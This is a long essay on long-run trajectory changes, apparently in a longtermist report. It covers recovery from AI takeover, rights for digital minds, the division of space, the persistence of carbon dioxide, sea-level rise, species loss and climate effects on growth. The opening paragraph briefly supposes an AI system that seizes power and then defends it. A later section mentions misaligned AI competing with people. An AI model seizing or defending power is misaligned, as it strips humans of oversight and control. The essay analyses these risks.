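The expected long-run loss also depends on whether people could regain control. If they had a three-in-four chance of doing so within a few centuries, the expected loss would fall from 40 points to about 10. Recovery seems less likely after an abrupt takeover, because a system that had seized power would presumably defend it. After a slow loss of influence, people might have no single opponent to defeat, but they would have to rebuild their place in an economy, a culture and a state that all worked without them.

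## The first rules for digital minds and for space

People will have to decide what they owe to digital minds (minds that run on computers and may have interests that count morally) and who gets the energy and matter beyond Earth. Bad decisions could do lasting damage even if people keep control of AI. Governments and companies might make both decisions within a few years of building AGI, perhaps without much thought, and those who gain from the first rules will have good reason to defend them.

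### Why digital minds could outnumber people

Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives a civilisation could support per century, depending on how far it spreads and whether digital life is possible.

| Where civilisation lives | Without digital life | With digital life |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10³⁴ |

Digital life multiplies the number by ten thousand on Earth and by a billion across the galaxy. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that this is because digital beings could copy themselves much faster than people can have children, and could run on less energy. They also wouldn't need air or mild temperatures, and could travel between stars far more easily.

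The table shows how many lives each place could hold and is not a forecast. The right-hand column also assumes that a computer can be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill think the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support this, but if computers can't be conscious, the galaxy could fill with programs that feel nothing. Still, even with only a 1% chance that digital minds count as much as people, the expected number of lives that count on a digital Earth is 10¹² per century, a hundred times the biological figure.

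### Errors in both directions

People own software today, and they might keep owning it after some of it becomes able to suffer. Property law would then govern the treatment of most beings in existence. Their owners would be used to the benefits and might not want to examine the arrangement closely.

Digital minds might not object, either. Forethought expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, because the companies want to keep the income from the systems' work. This would remove one way people have corrected such errors in the past. Enslaved people escaped, rebelled and published accounts of their lives, which helped end legal slavery. If companies trained digital minds to say they were content, later generations would have much less evidence of whether those minds were being mistreated.

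The opposite error is to give power to systems that have no interests, or that can multiply. Suppose each AI system gets one vote, and one of them copies itself every day, as does every copy. After 33 days there would be more than eight billion of them, enough to outvote everyone alive today. The need for hardware would slow this down, but a rich system could buy more. If systems that felt nothing could own property, and they earned money, reinvested it and never died, a growing share of the world's wealth would benefit nobody.

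Mistakenly giving digital minds the vote would probably be harder to undo than mistakenly denying them protection. A parliament that had denied protection could grant it later, but a parliament elected mostly by digital voters would be unlikely to take their votes away. This favours caution about political rights, but it's a weak reason to withhold protection from suffering, because the harm from waiting could be enormous and a ban on cruelty wouldn't give digital minds a voting majority.

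In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein worry that people and misaligned AI systems will compete much as hostile nations do. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems have something to gain from peace. MacAskill also thinks that welfare and economic rights could make a takeover less attractive to AI systems, but he warns that granting too many rights too early could raise the risk that people lose control.

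### Law and company policy so far

Some American legislators have already tried to limit the legal status of AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government bodies to recognise AI, animals, plants, bodies of water or astronomical objects as legal persons. In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

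Laws like these guard against giving AI power too early, and a later legislature could repeal them. But the Ohio bill would also decide by statute whether AI systems can feel anything, a factual question that nobody yet knows how to answer. Pressure may also build to give AI systems more legal powers. Corporations are already legal persons, and Forethought suggests businesses may find it useful to give capable AI agents similar powers, whether or not the agents have any interests.

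Anthropic has done the most visible work on the welfare of its models. It hired staff for this work, and in August 2025 it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude left the model's moral status open. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued instead that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

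Keeping an old model's weights costs little and leaves a decision open, because someone could run the model again if it turned out to have interests. Anthropic could drop its measures, and none of them gives a model property or a vote. MacAskill thinks people have discussed consciousness and welfare much more than economic and political rights, although those rights could have more effect on who runs the future.

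### How quickly settlement could begin

Space may need rules now, even though it seems remote. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could use a modest amount of energy to launch probes to every galaxy it can reach.

The work would start on Mercury, where machines would mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. The collectors would beam power back to the machines, which would then mine faster. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that machines starting with one square kilometre of solar panels would use up the whole planet in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

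The swarm would then power the launches. Each probe would carry a 30-gram payload able to build copies of itself and, eventually, whole factories. In the most expensive version, a probe uses nuclear fusion to brake and weighs 15 tonnes at launch, almost all of it there to slow down the 30 grams. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Accelerating one probe to 80% of the speed of light takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules.
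2. At that speed, probes could reach about 760 million galaxies. Sending two to each takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules.
3. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If the swarm captures a third of this and the launcher wastes half of what it receives, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ joules a second go into the probes.
4. Dividing the total by this rate gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

The flights themselves would take millions or billions of years. The launch time also rises in proportion to the payload's mass, and nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and start an industry. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight partly by comparison with acorns, which can weigh only about a gram and still grow into trees that make more acorns. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a much more conservative 1980 design, the same launches would take 11,400 years.

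MacAskill assumes small payloads when he writes in the Forethought essay that minutes or hours of solar energy might be enough, but his worry doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a country that built the swarm could dominate its rivals before it sent anything to another star. The decisive contest could therefore be over Mercury, and it could come decades after AGI, or sooner.

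### Holding a star system

The first division of space would matter much less if stronger groups could later take what they wanted. Territory is defence-dominant if it takes far fewer resources to hold than to conquer. MacAskill and Assadi, writing for Forethought, find it plausible that star systems would be defence-dominant once technology reaches its limits. Attackers would have to cross huge distances and hit targets that had moved since they last saw them. Defenders could put clouds of dust in the way, which would badly damage anything moving at nearly the speed of light. They could also threaten to destroy the system's resources, which would leave a conqueror with little.

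The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, works through the physics for two equally strong civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. He considers three weapons:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim using information that will be five million years out of date when the beam arrives. They could destroy anything in a predictable orbit around a star, but would mostly miss habitats that changed course at random.
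- **Projectiles** at 90% of light speed can steer towards moving targets. They also arrive at least 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and defenders need only push them slightly off course.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down, which takes thousands of years and shows everyone where they are. They then face an enemy whose factories are all close by.

Millidge says he isn't a physicist, and one of his numbers looks wrong. He thinks laser arrays thousands of kilometres wide could focus on a spot a few hundred kilometres across in Andromeda. But he also calculates that a telescope would have to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to pick out a single kilometre there. The same limit applies to focusing light, so hitting a 300-kilometre spot with visible light would take an array roughly 50 million kilometres wide. Attacks would therefore be harder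 than he thinks, which strengthens his conclusion.

The bigger difficulty is that Millidge's argument is about galaxies, while the first settlers would mostly be dividing up stars. The nearest star to the Sun is only 4.2 light years away. An attacker firing a laser from there would have to aim it using information that would be about eight years old when the beam arrived, and a projectile at 90% of light speed would give less than six months' warning. Defenders could still scatter their habitats, but they would give up some of the energy that made the star worth having. The case for defence-dominance is therefore considerably weaker between neighbouring stars than between galaxies.

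Millidge also assumes that the two sides are equally strong. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that his conclusion depends largely on this assumption. New colonies would be weak, and Millidge himself thinks an established civilisation could wipe out a young one using few resources. The lasting borders might then be those in place once colonies had grown strong enough to defend themselves, rather than those drawn at the start. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours allows for this when he describes the settlement phase as a land grab lasting a few million years, after which whoever holds a galaxy probably keeps it.

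### Dividing up space

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. The treaty doesn't settle whether a company may own what it digs up, but a 2015 American law allows American companies to own resources they extract from asteroids. Forethought says it is also unclear which private uses would break the treaty. The treaty's repeated phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies" suggests that its drafters mainly had the Moon in mind, although the rest of the Solar System contains vastly more resources.

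If nobody agrees on more detailed rules, whoever reaches a resource first will probably keep it. MacAskill considers alternatives, including an auction and a negotiated division according to some principle.

| Rule | Who gains most | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever can launch first | Countries race, and a brief lead becomes permanent |
| Auction | Whoever is richest at the time | Existing inequality becomes permanent |
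| Negotiated shares | Depends on the principle | The principle is mistaken, or nobody can enforce it |

Suppose a group of countries has 15% of the world's people and 60% of its wealth, and could launch space probes a year before anyone else. If all probes travel at the same top speed, the group's probes would arrive first everywhere, and under a first-come rule it could claim nearly everything. It might get about 60% in an auction, and 15% if everyone alive received an equal share. The choice among these rules would probably change the group's share more than any of its later policies.

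Auctions have the advantage that people who don't care about distant stars could sell their claims to people who do. But *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to a published scenario, AI 2040, in which some people buy up other people's galaxies. Wealth differences that happened to exist before AGI would then last as long as the property rights did. Everyone in the scenario is rich by today's standards, so the objection is mainly about power and fairness.

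Dividing the stars equally requires deciding who counts. If digital minds count, a group could claim more stars by making more copies. If they don't, most of the beings who ever live may start with nothing. Future generations have a claim too, but can't take part in the negotiations. Negotiators would also have to decide whether owners may do whatever they like with a star system, including creating beings that suffer terribly, and a rule against creating such beings could matter more than the exact shares.

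### Would the first rules last?

Most laws don't last long. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment and lifted the ban 14 years later. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving a year's notice. On this evidence, a bad law on AI rights or asteroid mining would probably be temporary.

However, opponents of the alcohol ban kept their votes and their money, whereas some first rules for digital minds and space would change who has the power to repeal them. If digital minds became most of the electorate, they would decide whether to keep the law that gave them the vote. If one country owned most of the Solar System, other countries could do little about it by leaving a treaty. Repeal would be even harder if AI systems enforced the rules. The risk of lasting error is therefore greatest for rules that hand out power. It is much lower for laws like Ohio's bill, unless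 they are still in force when AI systems take on law enforcement.

Distance is a serious problem for any plan to control settled space. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony on one side could wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other. Colonies might develop completely different values in that time. Defence-dominance would protect their borders, but the values of the people inside could still change. If values drifted far enough, who settled a system first would have little bearing on how good life there eventually became.

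Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal from the AI 2040 scenario that every space probe should carry a superintelligent AI to stop the new colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The AI has to prevent violations on the spot, because nobody could punish them in time. It could also preserve the colony's original values, if the founders wanted that. But the scheme fails if anyone launches a fast probe without such an AI, and it would enforce the agreed division of resources even if that division were unfair.

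Independent colonies might also endanger each other in ways that no border could stop. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay as possible ways to destroy a galaxy. Nobody knows whether the last two are possible. If 100,000 colonies each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of setting off such a disaster, one would be more likely than not within a thousand years. Secure property rights would then matter very little, and settlement would affect the long-run future mainly by changing the risk of extinction.

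The claim that defence would keep its advantage forever is a conjecture about technology that doesn't exist. Even if one side's advantage became permanent once technology reached its limits, nobody can say today whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a conflict between neighbouring stars.

### Delay and expiry dates

Since nobody knows the right rules yet, MacAskill mainly advises against making permanent ones. In the Forethought essay, he suggests temporarily restricting the use of space resources, perhaps under an agreement that takes effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System. He thinks lawmakers might accept such a clause without much resistance because most of them consider such travel a remote possibility.

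For laws and institutions that can't wait, he recommends reauthorisation clauses, which make them lapse after a fixed period, for example 20 years, unless legislators vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, because 20 years would seem like 2,000 to a digital mind that thinks a hundred times faster than a person.

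The satellite organisation Intelsat shows that temporary rules can help countries cooperate. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to MacAskill, starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date helps only if people can still reverse the decision when it arrives. Nobody can recall a probe that left ten years ago at nearly the speed of light, so a 20-year licence to settle other stars would be permanent in practice. Giving digital minds the vote would be similarly hard to reverse if they had become a majority of voters by the renewal date. Any delay therefore has to come before the first probe launches or digital minds get the vote. Expiry dates suit decisions that stay reversible, such as a ban on AI systems owning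 property, though good protections would also lapse if legislators lost interest in renewing them.

Delay also has a downside, because countries may find it easier to share before they know who is ahead. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes this case for some early agreements. If two countries each had an even chance of controlling everything, both might gladly accept a guaranteed half, since half of the reachable universe would give their citizens nearly everything they could want. Once one of them had a 95% chance of winning, it would have much less reason to settle for half.

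Countries could agree early on a minimum share for everyone and put an expiry date on the other rules. The minimum shares would reassure people only if they were permanent, so negotiators would need to decide at the start whether digital minds get one.

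## Carbon dioxide, sea level and species loss over thousands of years

Most of the AI cases last only if people or machines maintain them. A dictator has to hold on to power, and an AI that enforces a constitution has to keep checking itself against the original. The physical effects of climate change persist without maintenance. Part of the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that a power station emits today will still be in the air in 100,000 years unless somebody removes it. It is therefore fairly easy to show that these effects last, but much harder to show that they would leave people in the distant future worse off.

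### Why some of the carbon dioxide stays

CO₂ leaves the air through several natural processes, which overlap but run at very different speeds:

1. **Years to decades.** Surface seawater absorbs CO₂, which reacts with dissolved carbonate to form bicarbonate. Plants take up some more and store it in wood and soil.
2. **Centuries.** Currents carry the carbon-rich surface water into the deep ocean and bring up water that can absorb more.
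3. **Thousands of years.** The deep water, now more acidic, dissolves calcium carbonate on the seabed, much of it from the shells of dead sea creatures. Limestone on land also dissolves faster. Both reactions resupply the ocean with carbonate, so it can absorb more CO₂.
4. **Hundreds of thousands of years.** CO₂ in rainwater breaks down silicate rocks, and the carbon eventually ends up in new carbonate sediment. A warmer, wetter climate speeds this up, which slowly brings CO₂ back to its old level.

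The first two processes leave much of the CO₂ in the air, because each tonne that dissolves in the ocean uses up carbonate and makes the next tonne harder to absorb. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) compares the ocean and atmosphere to a bucket of seawater in contact with about two bucketfuls of gas. If nothing else reacted with them, 15–40% of the added CO₂ would stay in the gas forever. In the models it reviews, 20–35% remained in the air after this ocean uptake, which took 200 to 2,000 years.

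Lord, Ridgwell and colleagues (2016), in *An impulse response function for the “long tail” of excess atmospheric CO2*, simulated a million years of recovery after releases of different sizes. The smallest was 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 billion tonnes of CO₂, which is somewhat more than people have emitted so far. The ocean removes about 80% of it, reactions with carbonate remove another 12%, and the remaining 7–8% has to wait for silicate rocks. The rates that Lord and colleagues fitted to their results imply roughly these amounts left in the air:

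| Time after release | 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon | 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 17% | 30–40% |
| 10,000 years | 8% | 13% |
| 100,000 years | 5% | 5% |

There is probably too little recoverable fossil fuel for the larger release. John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a report on how much climate change matters for the far future, gives estimates of recoverable fossil fuels ranging from 1,000 to 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon.

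A newer model gives similar fractions. Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2*, found that 75% of the added CO₂ is gone within 197 to 1,820 years of the peak, depending on emissions, and that about 4.3% remains beyond 100,000 years. The models differ on the last process, silicate weathering, which has a characteristic time of about 270,000 years in Lord's model and 80,000–105,000 years in Kaufhold's, where weathering responds more strongly to warming. Unlike Lord's model, Kaufhold's includes plants and soils, which hold 4–13% of the carbon at the end of the simulation.

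Geological evidence also points to a slow recovery. About 55 million years ago, a large and fairly abrupt release of carbon warmed the planet, and sediment cores suggest that the carbon cycle took around 150,000 years to recover.

The ocean and land absorb a smaller share of the extra CO₂ each year as the places that take up carbon most easily fill up, so the common estimate that CO₂ lasts about a century is too low. Archer and colleagues trace that estimate partly to a simple division. When they wrote, the air held about 200 billion tonnes of extra carbon, and the ocean and land were each absorbing about 2 billion tonnes a year, which suggests a lifetime of 50 to 100 years. This calculation assumes that the share absorbed each year stays constant.

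Warming also fades more slowly than the CO₂ does, because an extra tonne has less effect when the air already contains a lot. If doubling CO₂ warms the planet by 3°C, a common central estimate, the CO₂ left from the 1,000-billion-tonne release would keep the Earth about 1.1°C warmer after 1,000 years, a little over half a degree after 10,000, and about a third of a degree after 100,000. This rough calculation leaves out changes in ice cover and in the Earth's orbit.

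### How much warming to expect

The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest annual projections. Current policies lead to as much as 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with further warming after that. Warming by 2100 would reach 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets.

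UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in the most optimistic pathway UNEP assessed, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. That would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

In 2022, Halstead put the most likely warming on current policy at around 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C. He expected policy to get stronger, noting that the US Senate had just passed the largest climate law in American history. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement. According to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, UNEP's outlook is worse than it was a year ago partly because of that withdrawal and partly because estimates of past emissions have risen. The new figure for current policies is close to Halstead's, so the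 improvement he expected has not yet appeared.

Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025) look beyond 2100 to the next thousand years in *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming*. They consider the most extreme emissions much less likely than before, but cannot rule out significant warming even with intermediate emissions, because nobody knows precisely how sensitive the climate is.

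### Committed sea-level rise

The sea has risen by 20 cm since 1901, and between 2006 and 2018 it rose by 3.7 mm a year, nearly three times as fast as from 1901 to 1971, according to RealClimate (2021). It will rise much further even if temperatures stop rising. Water expands as it warms, and the deep ocean takes many centuries to warm through. Ice sheets respond even more slowly. They are kilometres thick in places, and warmer air and water melt them mainly at the surface and edges, so they can keep shrinking for thousands of years before they come into balance with the new climate. Scientists call the rise that a given amount of warming will eventually cause "committed" sea-level rise.

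The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimated this commitment in 2021. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* gives the 2,000-year figures for 1.5, 2 and 5°C of warming, and the IPCC's chapter on sea level gives the others.

| Peak warming | Rise after 2,000 years | Rise after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2–3 m | 6–7 m |
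| 2°C | 2–6 m | 8–13 m |
| 3°C | 4–10 m | 10–24 m |
| 4°C | 12–16 m | 19–33 m |
| 5°C | 19–22 m | 28–37 m |

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* expresses high confidence that sea level will stay elevated for thousands of years, but low confidence in the specific figures. Those figures are consistent with what geologists know about earlier warm periods. About 125,000 years ago, the planet was 0.5–1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, a range that includes today's temperature, and the sea was 5–10 m higher than now.

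Halstead expected sea level to rise by 10 m over 10,000 years. That is towards the low end of what the IPCC considers possible at his warming figure of 2.7°C or UNEP's of 2.8°C, and a sea level rise of 20 m would also be defensible.

### Ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. As Greenland's ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground that is below sea level and slopes downwards inland. When warm water melts back the edge of the ice, the new edge is in deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows into the sea faster. Past some point, each ice sheet would keep shrinking even if the climate stopped warming.

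Halstead was most worried about West Antarctica if warming passes 3°C, and thought a collapse there could raise the sea by about 5 m in a century. More recent work puts the danger at lower temperatures but usually expects the ice to take much longer to disappear. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, an assessment led by the University of Exeter, says parts of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets may already have passed their tipping points. It considers warm-water coral reefs the first major system to pass its tipping point, which it estimates at 1.2°C of warming (central estimate). UNEP's 2026 report says every year above 1.5°C adds to the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean circulation and reefs, though it doesn't set tipping points for them.

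The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Rain and meltwater make the northern surface water less salty and so less likely to sink, which could shut the circulation down. A shutdown would make the North Atlantic region colder and drier, and would probably weaken the monsoons that farmers in India and West Africa rely on.

Two studies from 2025 give very different impressions of the risk that the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker et al.) subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse warming and extreme inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*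 (Drijfhout et al.) examined model runs that extend centuries further than usual. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of high-emission runs, 37% of intermediate-emission runs and 25% of low-emission runs. The results are partly compatible, since a weak circulation could survive after its northern part had collapsed, though it might do little to keep European winters mild or sustain African rain. Halstead estimated a 1–5% chance of collapse at 4°C of warming, but suspected that the models he drew on understated it.

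### Species loss and recovery

Climate change can eliminate a species by making its habitat too hot or dry faster than it can move or adapt. Mountain species may have no higher ground left to move to, and many others would have to cross farmland and cities to reach somewhere cooler.

In its 2022 report on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC estimated that 3–14% of assessed land species would face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5°C of warming, 3–18% at 2°C, 3–29% at 3°C and 3–48% at 5°C. Only the upper end of the range rises with warming, so the evidence is compatible with either a modest loss or a very large one. *Climate change extinctions* (Urban 2024) combined several hundred studies and estimated that about 5% of species would be at risk of extinction at 2.7°C and about 30% at 5.4°C. Both sets of figures are estimates of risk, and some of the threatened species would survive.

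The fossil record is less clear about how dangerous warming is. Halstead points out that hot periods and rapid warming in the past 145 million years have not coincided with ecological disaster, though earlier ones did. He discusses a theory that geography and ecology made life more vulnerable in those earlier periods. But ancient species didn't face people clearing forests and overfishing at the same time, so their survival is only limited reassurance.

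Biodiversity recovers extremely slowly from extinctions. Kirchner and Weil (2000), in *Delayed biological recovery from extinctions throughout the fossil record*, compared the rates at which marine groups vanished and new ones appeared over more than 500 million years. New groups tended to appear about 10 million years after a burst of extinctions. The delay was about the same when they excluded the five great mass extinctions, so recovery from even a smaller loss may take millions of years. A 10-million-year delay is many times as long as humanity has left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species.

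### What later people could reverse

The rise in CO₂ is the easiest of these changes to undo. Machines can filter CO₂ from the air, and new forests or crushed rock can absorb it. In UNEP's most optimistic pathway, people would have to remove and permanently store about 320 billion tonnes to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. That equals eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate, and UNEP doubts whether it is technically and economically achievable.

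Reversing more warming would require removing proportionally more CO₂. UNEP equates 200 billion tonnes of CO₂ with about 0.1°C, so cooling the planet from 2.8°C to 1.5°C would mean removing about 2,600 billion tonnes, or 65 years of emissions. At a hypothetical price of $100 a tonne, this would cost $260 trillion, more than two years of the world's current output. Nobody is likely to pay that much over a short period, but spread over a thousand years, the work would involve removing 2.6 billion tonnes a year for $260 billion, which even today's economy could afford. Better technology, perhaps developed by advanced AI, could make it cheaper.

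The ice sheets would keep melting during those thousand years, so a slow clean-up might come too late for them. Bochow and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, found that Greenland's threshold was between 1.7 and 2.3°C of warming in their simulations. Most of the ice survived even when temperatures went far above that, provided they fell back below 1.5°C within a few centuries. These results suggest that whether Greenland loses most of its ice depends on how long the warming lasts as well as how warm it gets.

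Restoring the old temperature may not bring back lost ice. In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2020), Garbe and colleagues simulated Antarctica as the climate warmed and then cooled again. The West Antarctic ice sheet didn't regrow to its present size until the world was at least 1°C colder than before industrialisation. A shrunken ice sheet has a lower, warmer surface, and its edges have retreated into deep water, so it needs a colder climate to regrow than the original sheet needed to survive. Rebuilding it from snowfall would also take thousands of years. People could in principle cool the planet that far and wait, but it's hard to see why they would, since the colder climate might do more harm than the higher sea level.

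The loss of a species is even harder to reverse. Someone with a complete genome and a closely related animal to carry the embryo might one day produce an animal very like the original. But a population needs many different genomes, a habitat, and often behaviour that the young learn from their parents. Biologists have not described most of the world's species. If an undescribed beetle disappears with its forest, nobody will have kept a sample, and no later technology could recover the information needed to recreate it.

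### Lasting change and human welfare

A coastline can change permanently without making people permanently worse off. The sea has risen by roughly 120 m since the coldest part of the last ice age. Hunters once lived on Doggerland, a plain between Britain and the Netherlands that is now the bottom of the North Sea. The flooding must have been a disaster for some of them, and the land has never come back. But people in Rotterdam are probably no poorer today because of it, since their city was built on the coast that existed by then.

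A rise of 10 m over 10,000 years would average 1 mm a year, much slower than today's rate. The sea would rise by 10 cm in a century, and people replace most buildings in that time. But the rise won't be that even. If West Antarctica collapsed as fast as Halstead feared, the sea would rise by 5 cm a year, about 13 times as fast as now, and many people would see their home cities flood within their lifetimes. That could be one of the worst events in history, but it wouldn't necessarily leave their descendants worse off a few thousand years later unless it also damaged something that people couldn't rebuild, such as their institutions.

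Some losses would remain. People whose island nation disappears would lose their homeland, and drowned river deltas would leave less good farmland for everyone. These losses would matter more to a civilisation that lives mostly on Earth than to one that spreads into space. But to count any of them as a trajectory change, we would have to estimate how much better life would have been with the old coastline, after people had thousands of years to adapt. The difference looks small for most places.

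Species loss is a stronger candidate for a lasting effect, at least for people who think that species matter in themselves. In Ord's terms, destroying a species is a loss, which grows with the length of time it would otherwise have survived. If only human welfare counts, the case is weaker. The Māori hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction about 600 years ago, and New Zealanders live well without it. They might live slightly better with it, but its absence has not been central to the country's history. Losing a large fraction of all species could harm people much more, because it could include pollinators, fisheries and sources of undiscovered medicines, and later people would have no way of knowing what they lacked.

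The longest-lasting effect of CO₂ emissions, a delay to the next ice age, might be good for people. Kaufhold and colleagues note in their paper on the lifetime of CO₂ that several studies project a significant delay. Ice sheets over Canada and Scandinavia would be far more disruptive than the fraction of a degree of warming left by then. But people who saw an ice age coming could warm the planet themselves, at a time and to a degree of their choosing, so the delay doesn't make today's emissions a favour to them. Still, because of this possible benefit, nobody can say with much confidence whether the last and longest part of the carbon tail will be good or bad for human welfare.

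## Lost growth and harder recovery in a warmer climate

Even if people adapted to new coastlines, a much warmer climate might leave them permanently worse off by slowing economic growth or reducing the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves and MacAskill raised both possibilities in a 2019 early version of *The case for strong longtermism*, where they gave climate change as an example of a persistent state other than extinction.

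In a footnote to the example, Greaves and MacAskill were more doubtful about how long the damage would last. If a hot planet is permanently worse to live on, the damage could last as long as the heat. But if the main harm comes from moving cities and changing crops over a few generations, it will end when that work is done. They thought it unclear which was true. In the 2021 version, they used advanced AI as their worked example instead.

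### Lower output and slower growth

Economists distinguish two kinds of damage. A level effect takes a fixed share off output, which then grows at its old rate. A growth effect lowers the growth rate, so the loss gets bigger every year. The table compares a level effect of 5% with a growth effect of 0.1 percentage points, assuming output would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| Years from now | Loss if output is 5% lower each year | Loss if growth is 1.9% instead of 2% |
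|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 9% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 63% |

People would be much richer than today in either case. After 100 years, output would be 7.2 times today's level without the damage, 6.9 times with the level effect and 6.6 times with the growth effect.

Growth effects look far more important for the long run in the bottom rows, but that depends on growth never stopping. At 2% a year, output would be about 400 million times today's level after 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill expected growth, or at least the wellbeing it brings, to level off within the next few thousand years.

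Suppose output levels off at 100 times what it is today. It would get there in 233 years at 2% growth and in 245 years at 1.9%, so the growth effect would delay this by 12 years. The delay is the reverse of what Ord calls an advancement, and the loss from it doesn't increase with the length of humanity's future. A level effect that persisted after growth stopped would reduce output at every later time. The level effect could therefore do more harm in the long run, unless slower growth also made output level off at a lower point.

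A loss of output can also cause a smaller loss of value, since people 100 times as rich as people today might hardly notice a 5% cut in their incomes. A lower carrying capacity would matter more if value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, because a population 5% smaller forever, with equally good lives, would make every moment 5% less valuable. But that limit makes no difference if the population never reaches it. Halstead also reads the research on farming as showing that the average person will eat more than today even at 4°C of warming, because better technology will more than offset the damage to harvests.

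### Learning from unusually hot years

Nobody has observed a modern economy in a permanently hotter world, so researchers look at what happened after unusually hot years. Suppose heat cuts a country's output from 100 to 99, and output returns to 100 when normal weather comes back. Growth is about one percentage point lower than usual in the hot year and one point higher in the next. Researchers who compare each year's growth only with the same year's temperature will count the fall but miss the rebound, and may conclude that permanent warming would cut growth by a full point every year.

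In *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025) used data from 1960 to 2019 to track output for years after each change in temperature. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected rise of 1°C cut output by about 1% in the same year, and the loss was slightly larger five years later. The loss persisted partly because about a fifth of the temperature rise remained after five years.

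Even so, the authors conclude that the effect on growth wears off. Across countries, income per person is 8.2% lower for each extra degree of average temperature. If heat permanently slowed growth, hot countries should have fallen steadily further behind. But from 1970 to 2019, growth was only 0.025 percentage points a year slower for each extra degree, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

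Countries avoid this partly by borrowing each other's technology. In Nath and colleagues' model, a country's technology level depends on its own level the year before, with a weight of 92.5%, and on the level in the leading countries, with a weight of 7.5%. With these weights, a country makes up half the ground it lost in a one-off setback within about nine years. If heat instead slowed its progress by 0.1 percentage points every year, the country would settle about 1.3% behind.

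| What warming does | World output in 2099 | Sub-Saharan Africa's output in 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the level only | 2–3% lower | 5% lower |
| Slows growth for years, then stops | 8–13% lower | 21% lower |
| Slows growth permanently | 20–30% lower | 88% lower |

The middle row gives the results of Nath and colleagues for 3.7°C of warming, and the other rows show what the rival assumptions typically imply. The choice of assumption matters most in hot countries. The estimates are also weakest there, because those countries will reach temperatures that no country in the data has experienced.

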